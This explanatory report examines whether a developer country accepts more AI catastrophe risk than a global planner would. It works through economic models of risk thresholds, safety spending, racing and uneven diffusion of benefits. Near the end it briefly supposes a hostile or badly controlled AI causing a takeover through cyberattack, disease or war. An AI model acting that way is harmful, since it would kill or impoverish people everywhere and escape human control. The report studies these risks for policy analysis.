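# Whether the globally optimal level of AI risk is lower than national choices imply

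## What an optimal level of AI risk means, for a nation and for the world

The optimal level of AI risk is the chance of catastrophe that a decision-maker does best to accept in return for the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence. Catastrophe here means an event caused by advanced AI that kills everyone, unless a passage says that some survive. Governments already make smaller trade-offs of this kind. For example, they set speed limits well above walking pace, which saves many people time but leads to some deaths. AI could kill everyone, yet the people who decide how much risk to run live in very few countries. People disagree about whether those countries accept more risk than would be best for the world. Most of the people who would die in a catastrophe live elsewhere, which suggests that they do. But the benefits of AI also cross borders, which counts against that conclusion.

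### Why the best level of risk can be above zero

Suppose we score how well a person's life goes, and the score is 100 without advanced AI, 110 with it if nothing goes wrong, and 0 if AI causes a catastrophe. At a 5% chance of catastrophe, the expected score with AI is 0.95 × 110 = 104.5, so AI is worth the risk. At 15%, the expected score is 93.5, which is worse than going without AI. The two options are equal when the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 100/110, or about 9%.

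That figure is the person's risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which deploying AI still raises the expected welfare of whoever is counted. In general it equals 1 − U0/U1, where U0 is welfare without AI and U1 is welfare with AI if all goes well. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones, uses the condition in this form. His small models are convenient for calculations across the whole subject.

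A threshold is the highest risk worth accepting, so if the same benefits were available at a 2% risk, nobody should prefer 9%. The number of people cancels out of the formula, so a billion people who each face the 100-or-110 gamble have the same threshold as one person who faces it alone. If the world's threshold differs from one country's, then, people elsewhere must stand to gain or lose in different proportions.

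The formula assigns death a value of zero and assumes that the only alternative to using AI is never using it. It leaves out the options of waiting and of spending money to make AI safer, both of which Jones lists as omissions. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Jones points out that many people feel the two are not equivalent, and that taking this feeling into account could lower the acceptable risk.

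### Utility and the value of a year of life

The scores of 100 and 110 were arbitrary. To get less arbitrary ones, economists use a utility function, u(c), which gives a person's welfare over a year at a level of consumption c. Extra consumption adds less and less welfare as people get richer. Utility curvature, written γ (gamma), is how fast this happens. Jones works with a standard family of functions:

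- u(c) = ū + log c, when γ = 1
- u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), for other values of γ

The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive compared with death, which has a welfare of zero. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. With γ above 1, a year's welfare never exceeds ū, no matter how high consumption rises.

Finding ū requires some evidence of how people weigh life against money. The quantity that carries this evidence is the value of a year of life:

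v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c)

The numerator is the welfare from one year alive. In the denominator, u′(c) is the welfare from one more dollar. Dividing by u′(c) converts the year's welfare into dollars, and dividing by c converts those dollars into years of that person's own consumption. For the United States, Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million. This is the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death, scaled up to one death, so a person would pay about $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. Dividing that by consumption per person, about $40,000, gives a v of about 6, which means a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

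For small gambles, that number is nearly enough to determine the acceptable risk. A person with v = 6 would accept about a one-sixth of 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for a lasting 1% rise in consumption. For large gambles, the curvature of utility becomes the main factor. The table applies 1 − U0/U1 to a single permanent jump in consumption, starting from v = 6 and assuming that consumption would otherwise stay constant.

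| Consumption after AI | Threshold, γ = 1 | Threshold, γ = 2 | Threshold, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Rises tenfold | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| Rises without limit | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

All three columns use the same American evidence about the value of life. Their results are fairly close for a doubling but very different for an unlimited gain. At γ = 1, any chance of survival would justify the gamble, which Jones finds unappealing and takes as a reason to prefer higher values of γ. But the figure of 6 comes from choices about small risks at ordinary incomes, and the calculation relies on γ to extend it to incomes and risks that nobody has faced.

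Consumption would not really stand still without AI, and Jones allows for this in a fuller model. He sets growth at 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, against a single risk of extinction at the start. With γ just above 1 the threshold is 35%. With γ at 2 it is 4.9%, and with γ at 3 it is 1.9%. Even if AI delivered unlimited consumption on the first day, the thresholds for γ of 2 and 3 would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%, since ordinary growth would have brought people a good part of the way to the limit anyway. (These figures leave out any effect of AI on how long people live, which changes them a great deal.)

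In another of Jones's models, society chooses how long to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending the world. The best policy is to continue until v(c) reaches 10, the ratio of the growth to the risk. As people get richer, life becomes worth more years of consumption, and eventually another year of growth isn't worth another 1% chance of losing everything. With γ = 1, v rises so slowly that reaching 10 takes 40 years and a 55-fold rise in consumption, at a total risk of about one in three. With γ = 2, it takes four and a half years and a 57% rise, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5, v is already above it, and it is best not to start for any of these values of γ. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures.

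This version is closer to what "optimal" ordinarily means, because the risk taken is the best one available rather than the highest tolerable one. In the 55-fold case, the gain in consumption would justify a risk of up to 40% if it came as a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, but a society free to choose its level of risk would stop at 33%.

### The nation and the planner

A developer country is one whose firms or government build the most capable AI and decide how fast to develop it. The United States is the clearest case, and China is close behind. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

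The global planner is an imagined decision-maker who counts the welfare of everyone in the world. If the planner and the developer country would choose different levels of AI risk, the cause is some spillover, meaning a benefit or harm that falls on people outside the country that made the decision. Human extinction would be a harmful spillover for everyone outside the developer country, while a medicine that an American firm designs with AI would be a beneficial one for patients in Kenya.

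The gap is the risk that nations accept minus the risk that the global planner would accept. Under these definitions it could be positive, zero or negative, although most discussion assumes that nations accept more risk than the planner would.

### Three things a "national choice" can mean

The risk that nations accept is ambiguous. It may mean a country's own optimum, which is the risk that would be best for its people if it acted alone and its government calculated correctly. A model can estimate this level, given some assumptions about gains and curvature.

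"National choices" may also refer to what rival countries end up choosing. Two developer countries might each prefer that both go slowly, yet both go fast because each fears the other will get ahead. The resulting risk can be higher than either would pick if it could set the pace for both. Amodei's position partly reflects this concern. He wants the industry to slow down, but rejects a halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Rivalry can therefore produce too much risk even where every country's own optimum matches the planner's.

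People also use the phrase to mean what governments are observed to do. In early December 2026, American companies still decide what to train and when, and Anthropic has just voluntarily delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. The Trump administration has a say over releases through a vetting scheme that is formally voluntary, though Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Three bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026), but none is law.

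It is very hard to derive a probability from any of this. The nearest thing to an official American threshold is in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, Trump told officials to develop a classified test of a model's skill at cyber operations and to set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. This threshold covers capability in one field and does not translate into odds of extinction. Outsiders also cannot check how officials apply it. The administration finished its testing framework in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Conner found it still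 unpublished in mid-October. The bills in Congress do not give a probability either, at least as Hashim and colleagues summarise them. Under the one they judge strongest, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seems "unacceptably dangerous".

Company heads sometimes estimate the risk from AI. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. But a future can go very badly without killing everyone, and he was estimating the risk he thinks exists, which may not be the highest risk he thinks worth taking.

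A government's conduct also reveals little about how much risk it would accept. Allowing a model's release shows, at most, that the government's threshold is above the risk it believes the model poses. If officials believe that the risk of extinction is one in a million, they will allow the release whether their threshold is 1% or 30%, so an observer learns almost nothing about the threshold from their decision. Restrictions are just as ambiguous. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved. The concern was hacking, so neither step shows what chance of human extinction the government would accept, and quite possibly no official had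 considered the question.

### Comparing like with like

Even when the nation's optimal level of risk is clear, it is easy to compare it with the optimum of a planner who values welfare differently. Suppose a developer country's leaders judge welfare with γ = 1, an economist writing on behalf of humanity prefers γ = 3, and AI would raise everyone's consumption tenfold. By the table above, the leaders would accept a risk of about 28% and the economist about 8%. This gap of 20 percentage points comes entirely from the difference in γ, and would be just as large if the leaders' country were the only one on Earth.

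A like-for-like comparison avoids this by changing only whose welfare counts. The nation and the planner must have the same utility curvature, discount the future in the same way and share one estimate of the danger. They must also use the same weights, whether utilitarian, prioritarian or Negishi, to add up the welfare of rich and poor.

Beliefs about how much AI will raise incomes change U1 and therefore the threshold, while beliefs about how likely catastrophe is change the decision but not the threshold. Two governments with the same 8% threshold will decide differently if one puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and the other at 20%. The remedy for that disagreement is better evidence about AI, since giving foreigners a vote would not settle it.

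In an interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person does. If he is right, and if those entrepreneurs set the pace, a developer country could run more risk than its own citizens want. A planner who counted only Americans would object to that as readily as one who counted everybody, so national borders don't explain this excess risk. To isolate the part of the gap that borders do explain, the comparison must exclude such disagreements and whatever risk rivalry adds. It therefore has to start from the country's own optimum, based on the same values and beliefs that the global planner uses, rather than from what the country's government or companies are doing.

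## The case that nations accept too much risk

The standard argument that nations accept too much AI risk resembles the usual economic argument about pollution. A factory owner who pays for none of the damage from the factory's smoke will make more smoke than is good for the town. Applied to AI, the argument has two premises and two steps:

1. An AI catastrophe would kill people in every country.
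2. A developer country counts only its own people when it decides how much risk to run.
3. So it ignores most of the harm that a catastrophe would do.
4. So it accepts more risk than the global planner would.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave an influential version of this argument in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. The book covers all existential risks, which include human extinction and any collapse from which humanity could never recover. Ord estimates the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe over the coming century at about one in ten. Protection from these risks benefits everyone on Earth, so a government that pays for it gains only its own people's share.

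Population figures show roughly how small that part is. The United States has about 340 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, so if its government counts only Americans, it values protection at about one twenty-fourth of what it is worth to everyone alive. For Australia, with about 28 million people, the fraction is nearer one three-hundredth. Ord adds that protection also benefits future generations, who have no say today. That is a separate problem, since a government could neglect its own unborn citizens even if there were no other countries.

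Premise 2 is slightly exaggerated, because governments care somewhat about foreigners. But even if the United States gave each foreigner a tenth of the weight it gives a citizen, it would count the equivalent of only about 14% of the lives at stake, so step 3 doesn't depend on governments being perfectly selfish. The argument's weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4, which works better for some decisions than for others.

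### Spending on safety

One decision is how much to spend on making AI safer. The country pays the whole bill, while the reduction in risk protects everyone. Let W be the welfare that a catastrophe would destroy worldwide, and s the country's share of it. Then:

A cut in risk of size Δ is worth Δ × s × W to the country and Δ × W to the planner.

Since s is less than 1, the planner would fund some projects that the country would not. Suppose a $10 billion project would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. At $10 million per statistical life, that is worth $3.4 billion to 340 million Americans, so a government that counts only Americans would turn it down. If everyone in the world put the same value on their lives, the project would be worth $82 billion. People in poorer countries can't afford to pay that much for safety, but if willingness to pay is proportional to income,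 and Americans earn roughly a quarter of the world's income, the project is still worth about $14 billion, which is more than it costs.

Economists call a benefit of this kind a public good. Nobody can be excluded from it, and one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) examine how well the concept fits AI safety. The familiar problem with public goods is free-riding, because each country gets the protection whether or not it contributes and so has a reason to rely on others.

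How serious this problem is depends on the type of safety work, as Blomquist and colleagues point out. A breakthrough in verifying how AI systems behave could come from one country and spread to all the others. Monitoring is more like disease control, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. A country therefore gains less from monitoring its own companies if other countries don't monitor theirs. Blomquist and colleagues also raise the possibility that some states are a "privileged group", meaning they gain enough from a public good to provide it even if nobody else contributes.

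### How much a selfish country should spend

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) suggests that the United States may well be accepting too much risk from AI. Jones starts with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting back their economic activity, which cost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be worthwhile. Jones admits that the comparison is loose, partly because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

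The value of a statistical life gives him a firmer basis. If that value is $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to one person, more than the average American's share of a year's GDP (about $85,000). If the risk would arrive within the next 10 to 20 years, paying 5–10% of income a year to avoid it could be justified.

This assumes that the money would remove the risk completely, but it might remove only some of it. Jones's baseline case therefore assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

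Nobody knows the right values for these inputs, so Jones runs 10 million simulations that draw them from wide ranges, with the initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. On average, the best level of spending is 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations. If future generations together get as much weight as today's population, the average rises to 18.4%.

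The percentages depend on the ranges that Jones chose. There is hardly any evidence on how much safety a given sum would buy, so 65% is not the probability that spending 1% of GDP would be wise. The calculation still shows that large sums can be worthwhile even if the distant future is given no weight.

Jones's model shows that spending to reduce AI risk can be worthwhile even for a government that cares about nobody abroad. The model has no separate countries, only one representative person with an American's income and value of life, so we can read it as a calculation for the United States alone. On that reading, the government should spend at least 1% of GDP, or close to $300 billion a year, under most of his assumptions. If it spends far less, national borders can't explain the shortfall, because the benefit to Americans alone would justify that amount. Borders explain only why it doesn't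 spend the additional amount that a global planner would want.

The standard argument is much stronger for smaller countries. In Jones's model, a country should spend anything on safety only if the effectiveness of spending, multiplied by the value of the lives it could save, is more than 1. In his baseline case the product is about 3. If the same population were divided into ten equal countries that acted separately, each could buy only about a tenth as much safety with the same share of its income. The product for each country would fall to about 0.3, and its best selfish policy would be to spend nothing. If the ten countries decided together, they would spend 15.8% of their joint GDP.

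In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture given in May, the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh gives five reasons why societies spend too little on preventing extinction. One is free-riding between countries. He also argues that unborn people have no voice, that the true risk may be higher than officials think, and that voters rarely reward a government for a disaster that didn't happen. Those three problems would remain if the world had only one country. The fifth reason is that innovators have stronger incentives to make a technology powerful than to make it safe, because rivals and future generations share the benefits of safety. That could happen between companies in one country as easily as between countries.

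### The pace of AI

A country also decides how fast to develop and deploy AI. If it slows down, its own people wait longer for the benefits, and so do any foreigners who would have shared in them. A government that counts only its own people therefore ignores both the risk to foreigners and the delay in their benefits.

Suppose a developer country's people would receive 4% of the world's welfare gains from AI and suffer 4% of the losses in a catastrophe. Its government counts 4% of both the benefit and the harm that a global planner would count, so it makes the same choice as the planner. With the same share of the losses, the government would accept too much risk if its people received half of the gains, and would be too cautious if they received 2%. The standard argument's conclusion about pace therefore depends on a further premise, that the developer country gets a larger share of the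 benefits than of the harm.

The two decisions overlap in practice. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, for instance when a better understanding of how a model works leads to more sophisticated uses. A government that pays for such research may unintentionally speed up AI, which brings people abroad extra benefits and dangers as well as protection.

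Leigh comes close to stating the missing premise in the Australian Treasury lecture, where he says that firms and states "capture much of the upside" of risky new technologies and bear only a fraction of the downside. This is plausible for a firm, because its owners and employees are a tiny part of the population at risk. Whether it is true of a country depends on how the benefits of AI are divided between its own people and everyone else, which Leigh does not estimate.

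The concerns of developing countries are evidence both for and against the premise. Blomquist and colleagues report that these countries may see safety requirements as a threat to their development, much as they feared that limits on carbon emissions would hold back their industries. That fear makes little sense unless they expect to gain from faster progress. But they also risk being locked out of the benefits of AI, which would make the premise more likely to hold.

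### Tan's model, where the winner takes everything

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, has a formal model in which the premise is true by assumption. Two rivals are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which could do any intellectual work that people can do. The first to deploy it pays a cost, I. If the system is safe, it produces a prize, V, and the follower receives a share, S, of that prize. If the system is unsafe, each side suffers a loss of D. With π as the probability that the system is safe, the expected payoffs are:

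- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D
- Planner, who adds the two together: πV − 2(1 − π)D − I

The planner counts ruin twice because both sides suffer it, but counts the prize once because the two sides divide it. Tan sets S close to zero because the first country with AGI would, on his account, dominate the other militarily and economically. The leader then expects the whole prize and half of the ruin. So even a leader that has no rival to worry about and takes full account of its own possible ruin deploys too early from the planner's point of view.

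This result changes if the follower gets more of the prize. As an illustration, suppose the system is 90% likely to be safe, each side would lose 100 from ruin, and deployment costs 5. The table gives the smallest prize that would make deployment worthwhile.

| Follower's share of the prize | Smallest prize for a leader without a rival | Smallest prize for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 27.8 |
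| 25% | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| 40% | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 27.8 |

As the follower's share rises, the leader gets less of the prize for the same risk of ruin, so it waits for a bigger prize before deploying. At 40% it makes the same choice as the planner. At 50% it is more cautious than the planner, because it splits the prize equally but pays the deployment cost alone. The leader therefore takes excessive risk in this comparison because the model assumes that the winner takes everything. Tan's argument for that assumption relies on what AGI might be able to do, which can't be tested until AGI exists.

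Tan focuses on what happens when the two sides race. Each side then compares leading with following, and since it would suffer the same ruin either way, the size of D doesn't affect its choice. With the numbers above and no sharing, a racing country would deploy once the prize reached 5.6, however severe the ruin. Tan proposes sharing the prize and requiring the leader to post a large sum that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. Both remedies address rivalry, which a like-for-like comparison leaves out.

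Tan's planner also counts only the two contestants' gains and losses. Including people in other countries would add to the harm from ruin, and would add to the benefits if some of the prize reached them.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Another argument for this conclusion is that the planner would accept close to zero risk. If so, almost any country that builds advanced AI is accepting too much.

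*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a world that grows at 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over running the economy and growth is much faster, but AI might kill everyone immediately. If growth with AI is 30% a year and the planner discounts future welfare at 1% a year, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is 69% with γ = 1 and about seven in a million with γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner regard γ above 1 as more realistic and conclude that the planner would often prefer not to develop such AI at all. They also find that even the planner with γ = 1, who would accept a large risk to get AI, would pay a great deal to reduce that risk.

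For the same curvature and a fairly similar choice between slow and fast growth, Jones's earlier model gave a threshold of 4.9%, about 7,000 times as high as seven in a million. The main reason for the difference is that the two models rest on very different assumptions about how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner set welfare at zero for someone who consumes only enough to subsist, and their results imply that people start out consuming about 47,000 times that amount. With γ = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with Jones's figure of six, which came from American evidence.

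A person with such preferences would refuse to double their income for life if it carried a one-in-90,000 chance of death. Americans' risk of dying on the roads each year is about ten times as large. The figure of seven in a million is therefore weak evidence that the planner would reject advanced AI. With γ = 1 and the same starting point, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption, much closer to Jones's estimate.

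Growiec and Prettner's model has no separate nations, and a single country with the same values and growth prospects as their planner would have the same threshold. Even a better estimate of that threshold therefore wouldn't show whether nations accept more risk than the planner would.

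## What decides whether the world would accept more or less

The standard argument lacks a premise about who receives AI's benefits, which can be stated exactly using Jones's formula for the risk threshold. The method is to find each country's threshold, then add the countries together to see how much risk a planner who counted all of them would accept. The derivation and worked examples are this report's own arithmetic.

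### Adding the countries together

A country's risk threshold is 1 − U0/U1, where U0 is the total welfare of its people without AI and U1 is their total welfare if AI succeeds. This equals (U1 − U0)/U1, the gain from AI as a fraction of all the welfare people would have after it succeeded. The planner applies the same formula to the world's totals. Since each country's gain equals its threshold multiplied by its U1:

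Planner's threshold = sum of (threshold × U1) over all countries ÷ sum of U1 over all countries

The planner's threshold is an average of the countries' thresholds, weighted by each country's welfare after success. If every country had a threshold of 10%, the planner's would also be 10%, whether the developer country had 4% of the world's people or 90%, because foreigners would add to the harm from a catastrophe and the benefits of success in the same proportion. The number of foreigners exposed therefore doesn't by itself create a gap between the planner's threshold and the developer's, which differ only if foreigners' thresholds, on average, differ from the developer's.

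The developer country would accept more risk than the planner would if its people's share of the world's gains from AI is larger than their share of the world's existing welfare.

The planner in Tan's model is more cautious than the leader because it counts ruin for both sides but only one prize, V. If each side gained V from a safe system, the planner would count two prizes and, leaving aside the cost of deployment, would make the same choice as either side alone.

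Population cancels in a similar way in the model where Jones lets society choose how long to run the AI. Another year is worthwhile as long as:

δ × (N/ρ) × v(c) ≤ g × (N/ρ)

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth that AI brings, N is the number of people and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the expected value of the lives lost, and the right side is the value of the extra growth. N/ρ is on both sides and cancels because Jones's N people are all alike. If people differ, the size of each group affects the average, but the planner's threshold always stays between the lowest and highest national thresholds.

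The acceptable risk also depends on whether AI changes the number of people. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) assumes that successful AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. For a planner who adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, this raises the acceptable risk from 30% in Jones's version to 52%, because success now creates more people as well as making them better off. harsimony is wary of this result. The acceptable risk in that model rises linearly with population growth, so fast enough growth would justify a risk above 100%, which is meaningless. A planner who counted only people who exist now would ignore the extra people.

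The average also helps separate the effect of borders from other reasons thresholds differ. According to *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even bigger ones. The number of people at risk can't explain that difference, since it cancels out. A more likely explanation is that humanity's interests include future generations, which a selfish actor ignores. A planner who also ignored future generations would lose that reason for caution, no matter how many countries they counted.

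The formula also does not depend on measuring welfare by consumption. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses one of the same form for years of life. He calculates that if AI raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would lengthen the average life at any risk below about 97%. In this version, the planner's threshold is still a weighted average, and the weights are the years of life each country would have after success.

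### One rich country and everyone else

Suppose the developer country has 4% of the world's people, each with a consumption of 1. Everyone else has a consumption of 0.2. Welfare is logarithmic:

u = 6 + ln c

When γ = 1, the value of a year of life, v(c), equals u(c), so the constant of 6 reproduces Jones's American figure. Welfare starts at 6 for a person in the developer country and at 6 + ln 0.2, or 4.39, for a person elsewhere.

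If AI succeeds, it multiplies consumption in the developer country by 4. Welfare there rises by ln 4, from 6 to 7.39, and the developer's threshold is 1 − 6/7.39 = 18.8%.

The effect on other countries depends on the diffusion share, which is their log income gain from AI divided by the developer's. At a share of 1, their consumption also rises fourfold. At a share of 0.5, their welfare rises by half of ln 4, so their consumption doubles.

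In a world of 100 people with a share of 0.5, the 4 in the developer country go from 6 to 7.39 each, and the other 96 go from 4.39 to 5.08 each. The total rises from 445.5 to 517.6, so the planner's threshold is 1 − 445.5/517.6 = 13.9%. The developer's threshold is 18.8% at every share. The table gives the results for other shares.

| Diffusion share | Consumption in other countries | Their threshold | Planner's threshold |
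|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | Rises 1.4-fold | 7.3% | 8.0% |
| 0.5 | Doubles | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.73 | Rises 2.8-fold | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| 1 | Rises fourfold | 24.0% | 23.7% |

In every row, 96% of the world's people live outside the developer country, and a catastrophe would kill all of them. Yet the gap falls from about 17 or 18 percentage points in the first row to about minus 5 in the last, where the developer is more cautious than the planner. At a share of 0.5, the developer's people have 5.4% of the existing welfare but would get 7.7% of the gains, so the developer accepts too much risk. At a share of 1, they would get only 4% of the gains, so the developer accepts too little.

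The planner's threshold stays close to the other countries' threshold because most of the world's people live in those countries. If the developer country had 20% of the world's population instead of 4%, the planner's threshold at a diffusion share of 0.25 would be 10.5% rather than 8.0%. Once the thresholds differ for some other reason, the developer country's population affects how wide the gap is.

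Even with no diffusion, the planner would accept a 1.2% risk to everyone for benefits that go only to the 4% of people in the developer country, because the planner adds up welfare without considering who bears the risk. An uneven spread of benefits raises the same difficulty. Suppose half of the people outside the developer country get a diffusion share of 1 and the other half get nothing. The planner's threshold depends only on the average share, which is 0.5, so it is 13.9%, as in the table. But the first half would accept a risk of 24%, while the second half has no reason to accept any.

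### The break-even diffusion share

At a diffusion share of 0.73, the planner and the developer have the same threshold. To see where this number comes from, compare each group's gain with what it already has. The developer's people gain ln 4 on top of 6. People elsewhere gain the diffusion share times ln 4 on top of 4.39. The two proportions are equal when:

Diffusion share = v(rest)/v(developer) = 4.39/6 = 0.73

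Below this share, the developer accepts more risk than the planner would. Above it, the developer accepts less.

The ln 4 is on both sides and cancels, so with logarithmic utility the break-even share would be 0.73 whether AI doubled the developer's consumption or raised it a hundredfold. This is useful because nobody knows how large the gains from AI will be, and people who disagree about them can still agree on how far the benefits must spread. The break-even share doesn't depend on the probability of catastrophe either.

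The break-even share is below 1 because poorer people have less welfare to lose in this example, so a smaller proportional gain justifies the same risk to their lives. The share would be 0.88 if people elsewhere consumed half as much as the developer's people, and 0.50 if they consumed a twentieth as much.

For other values of utility curvature, the ratio of v(rest) to v(developer) is exact only for small gains. When γ is above 1, v(c) rises more steeply with income, so the ratio is lower and the benefits don't have to spread as far. The true diffusion share has to be determined empirically, not from the formula.

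The same break-even point applies when the developer can choose how long to run the AI, although the choices on either side of it are further apart. In Jones's case with γ = 1, AI adds 10% a year to consumption at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and the developer runs it for 40 years, at a total risk of 33%. If each year of AI also raises welfare elsewhere by the diffusion share times the developer's gain, the planner stops when another year's total gains across everyone no longer cover the expected loss of life.

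| Diffusion share | How long the planner would run the AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Not at all | 0% |
| 0.5 | 14 years | 13% |
| 0.73 | 40 years | 33% |
| 1 | 55 years | 43% |

At a share of 0.25, the planner would accept an 8% risk for a single fourfold jump in the developer's consumption. But here the world's yearly gain is too small to justify even the first year's 1% risk, so the planner would never start. Different yearly rates of growth and risk would change every row except the break-even share.

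### Catastrophes that some countries survive

So far a catastrophe has killed everyone, which means that every country loses all of its welfare. Suppose instead that some people survive, and that the catastrophe destroys a fraction L of a country's welfare. L would be 0.25 if a quarter of the population died and life for the rest went on as before. With p for the probability of catastrophe and G for the gain from success, U1 − U0, the country breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

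(1 − p) × G = p × L × U0

Its threshold is therefore:

G/(G + L × U0)

When L is 1, this is the original formula. A smaller L raises the threshold, since there is less to lose. The planner again adds up every country's gains and losses, and the result is still a weighted average. Each country's weight is now G + L × U0, the difference between its welfare after success and its welfare after a catastrophe.

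A catastrophe that spares some countries can create a gap on its own or reverse an existing one. The next table uses the two-group example with a diffusion share of 0.5.

| L for the developer | L for other countries | Developer's threshold | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 31.6% | 24.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 31.6% | 38.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 48.0% | 25.0% |

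In the third row, the developer country is hit harder than the rest of the world, and the planner would accept more risk than that country would. In the last row, the developer country has some protection and would accept nearly twice as much risk as the planner.

The break-even diffusion share changes in proportion to the relative losses. With logarithmic utility, it is v(rest)/v(developer) multiplied by L(rest)/L(developer). If people elsewhere would lose half as large a fraction of their welfare, the share falls from 0.73 to 0.37. If they would lose twice as large a fraction, the share rises to 1.46, so AI would have to raise their incomes proportionally more than the developer's before the planner would accept as much risk.

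A catastrophe might also kill nobody and permanently halve everyone's consumption. With logarithmic utility, each person then loses ln 2, or 0.69. That is 12% of a person's welfare in the developer country and 16% elsewhere, and the break-even share is exactly 1. In this example, poorer countries are therefore willing to accept more risk when the danger is to life, but not when it is only to income.

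Tan's model gives both sides equal losses, but Tan acknowledges that exposure probably varies in practice and leaves the question to future research. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how well different places could withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, infrastructure collapse and pandemics. It does not examine an AI takeover, but a hostile or badly controlled AI might do its damage through a cyberattack, an engineered disease or a war, so the findings give some idea of which countries would suffer most.

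A cyberattack that destroyed infrastructure might hurt the country developing the AI most. Jehn and colleagues found that the more a society depends on digital technology, the more vulnerable it is to such a disaster. Ukraine switched its electrical grid to manual control after Russian cyberattacks, but doing this is harder with a more modern grid. Smallholder farmers who use little fertiliser or pesticide could probably keep up their food production even if industry collapsed, whereas industrial farms would lose the inputs they rely on.

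Nuclear war would also be especially bad for the countries that lead in AI. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, so both are likely targets. Cooling from the smoke would be worst at high northern latitudes, and the Southern Hemisphere would probably fare better.

A pandemic would probably hit poorer countries harder. Jehn and colleagues link better outcomes to wealth, strong health systems and effective government, and they describe African societies as highly vulnerable. But wealth is only part of the explanation. Islands were generally less prepared for Covid-19, yet they had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. The United States did badly even though it scores near the top of an international index of epidemic readiness.

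Poorer countries may also lose more when AI systems themselves fail. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that countries that adopt AI built elsewhere are especially vulnerable, because governments differ widely in their ability to audit and monitor complex systems. Better-governed countries are still exposed through shared infrastructure and supply chains. This is a plausible account of why L might be higher outside the developer country, but it doesn't measure the difference.

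The places most likely to escape a disaster have little effect on the planner's average. Australia, which does best in the review by Jehn and colleagues, has only about one three-hundredth of the world's people. The researchers stress that their country findings are illustrative and that no place is safe from everything. L can also be well above zero in a country that escapes the initial damage. New Zealand is remote and produces a lot of food, but its current production of frost-resistant crops could not feed all its citizens after a nuclear war, according to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*. The direction of the effect on the gap therefore depends on the type of catastrophe, and working out its size would require estimating average losses among billions of people in India, Africa and elsewhere.

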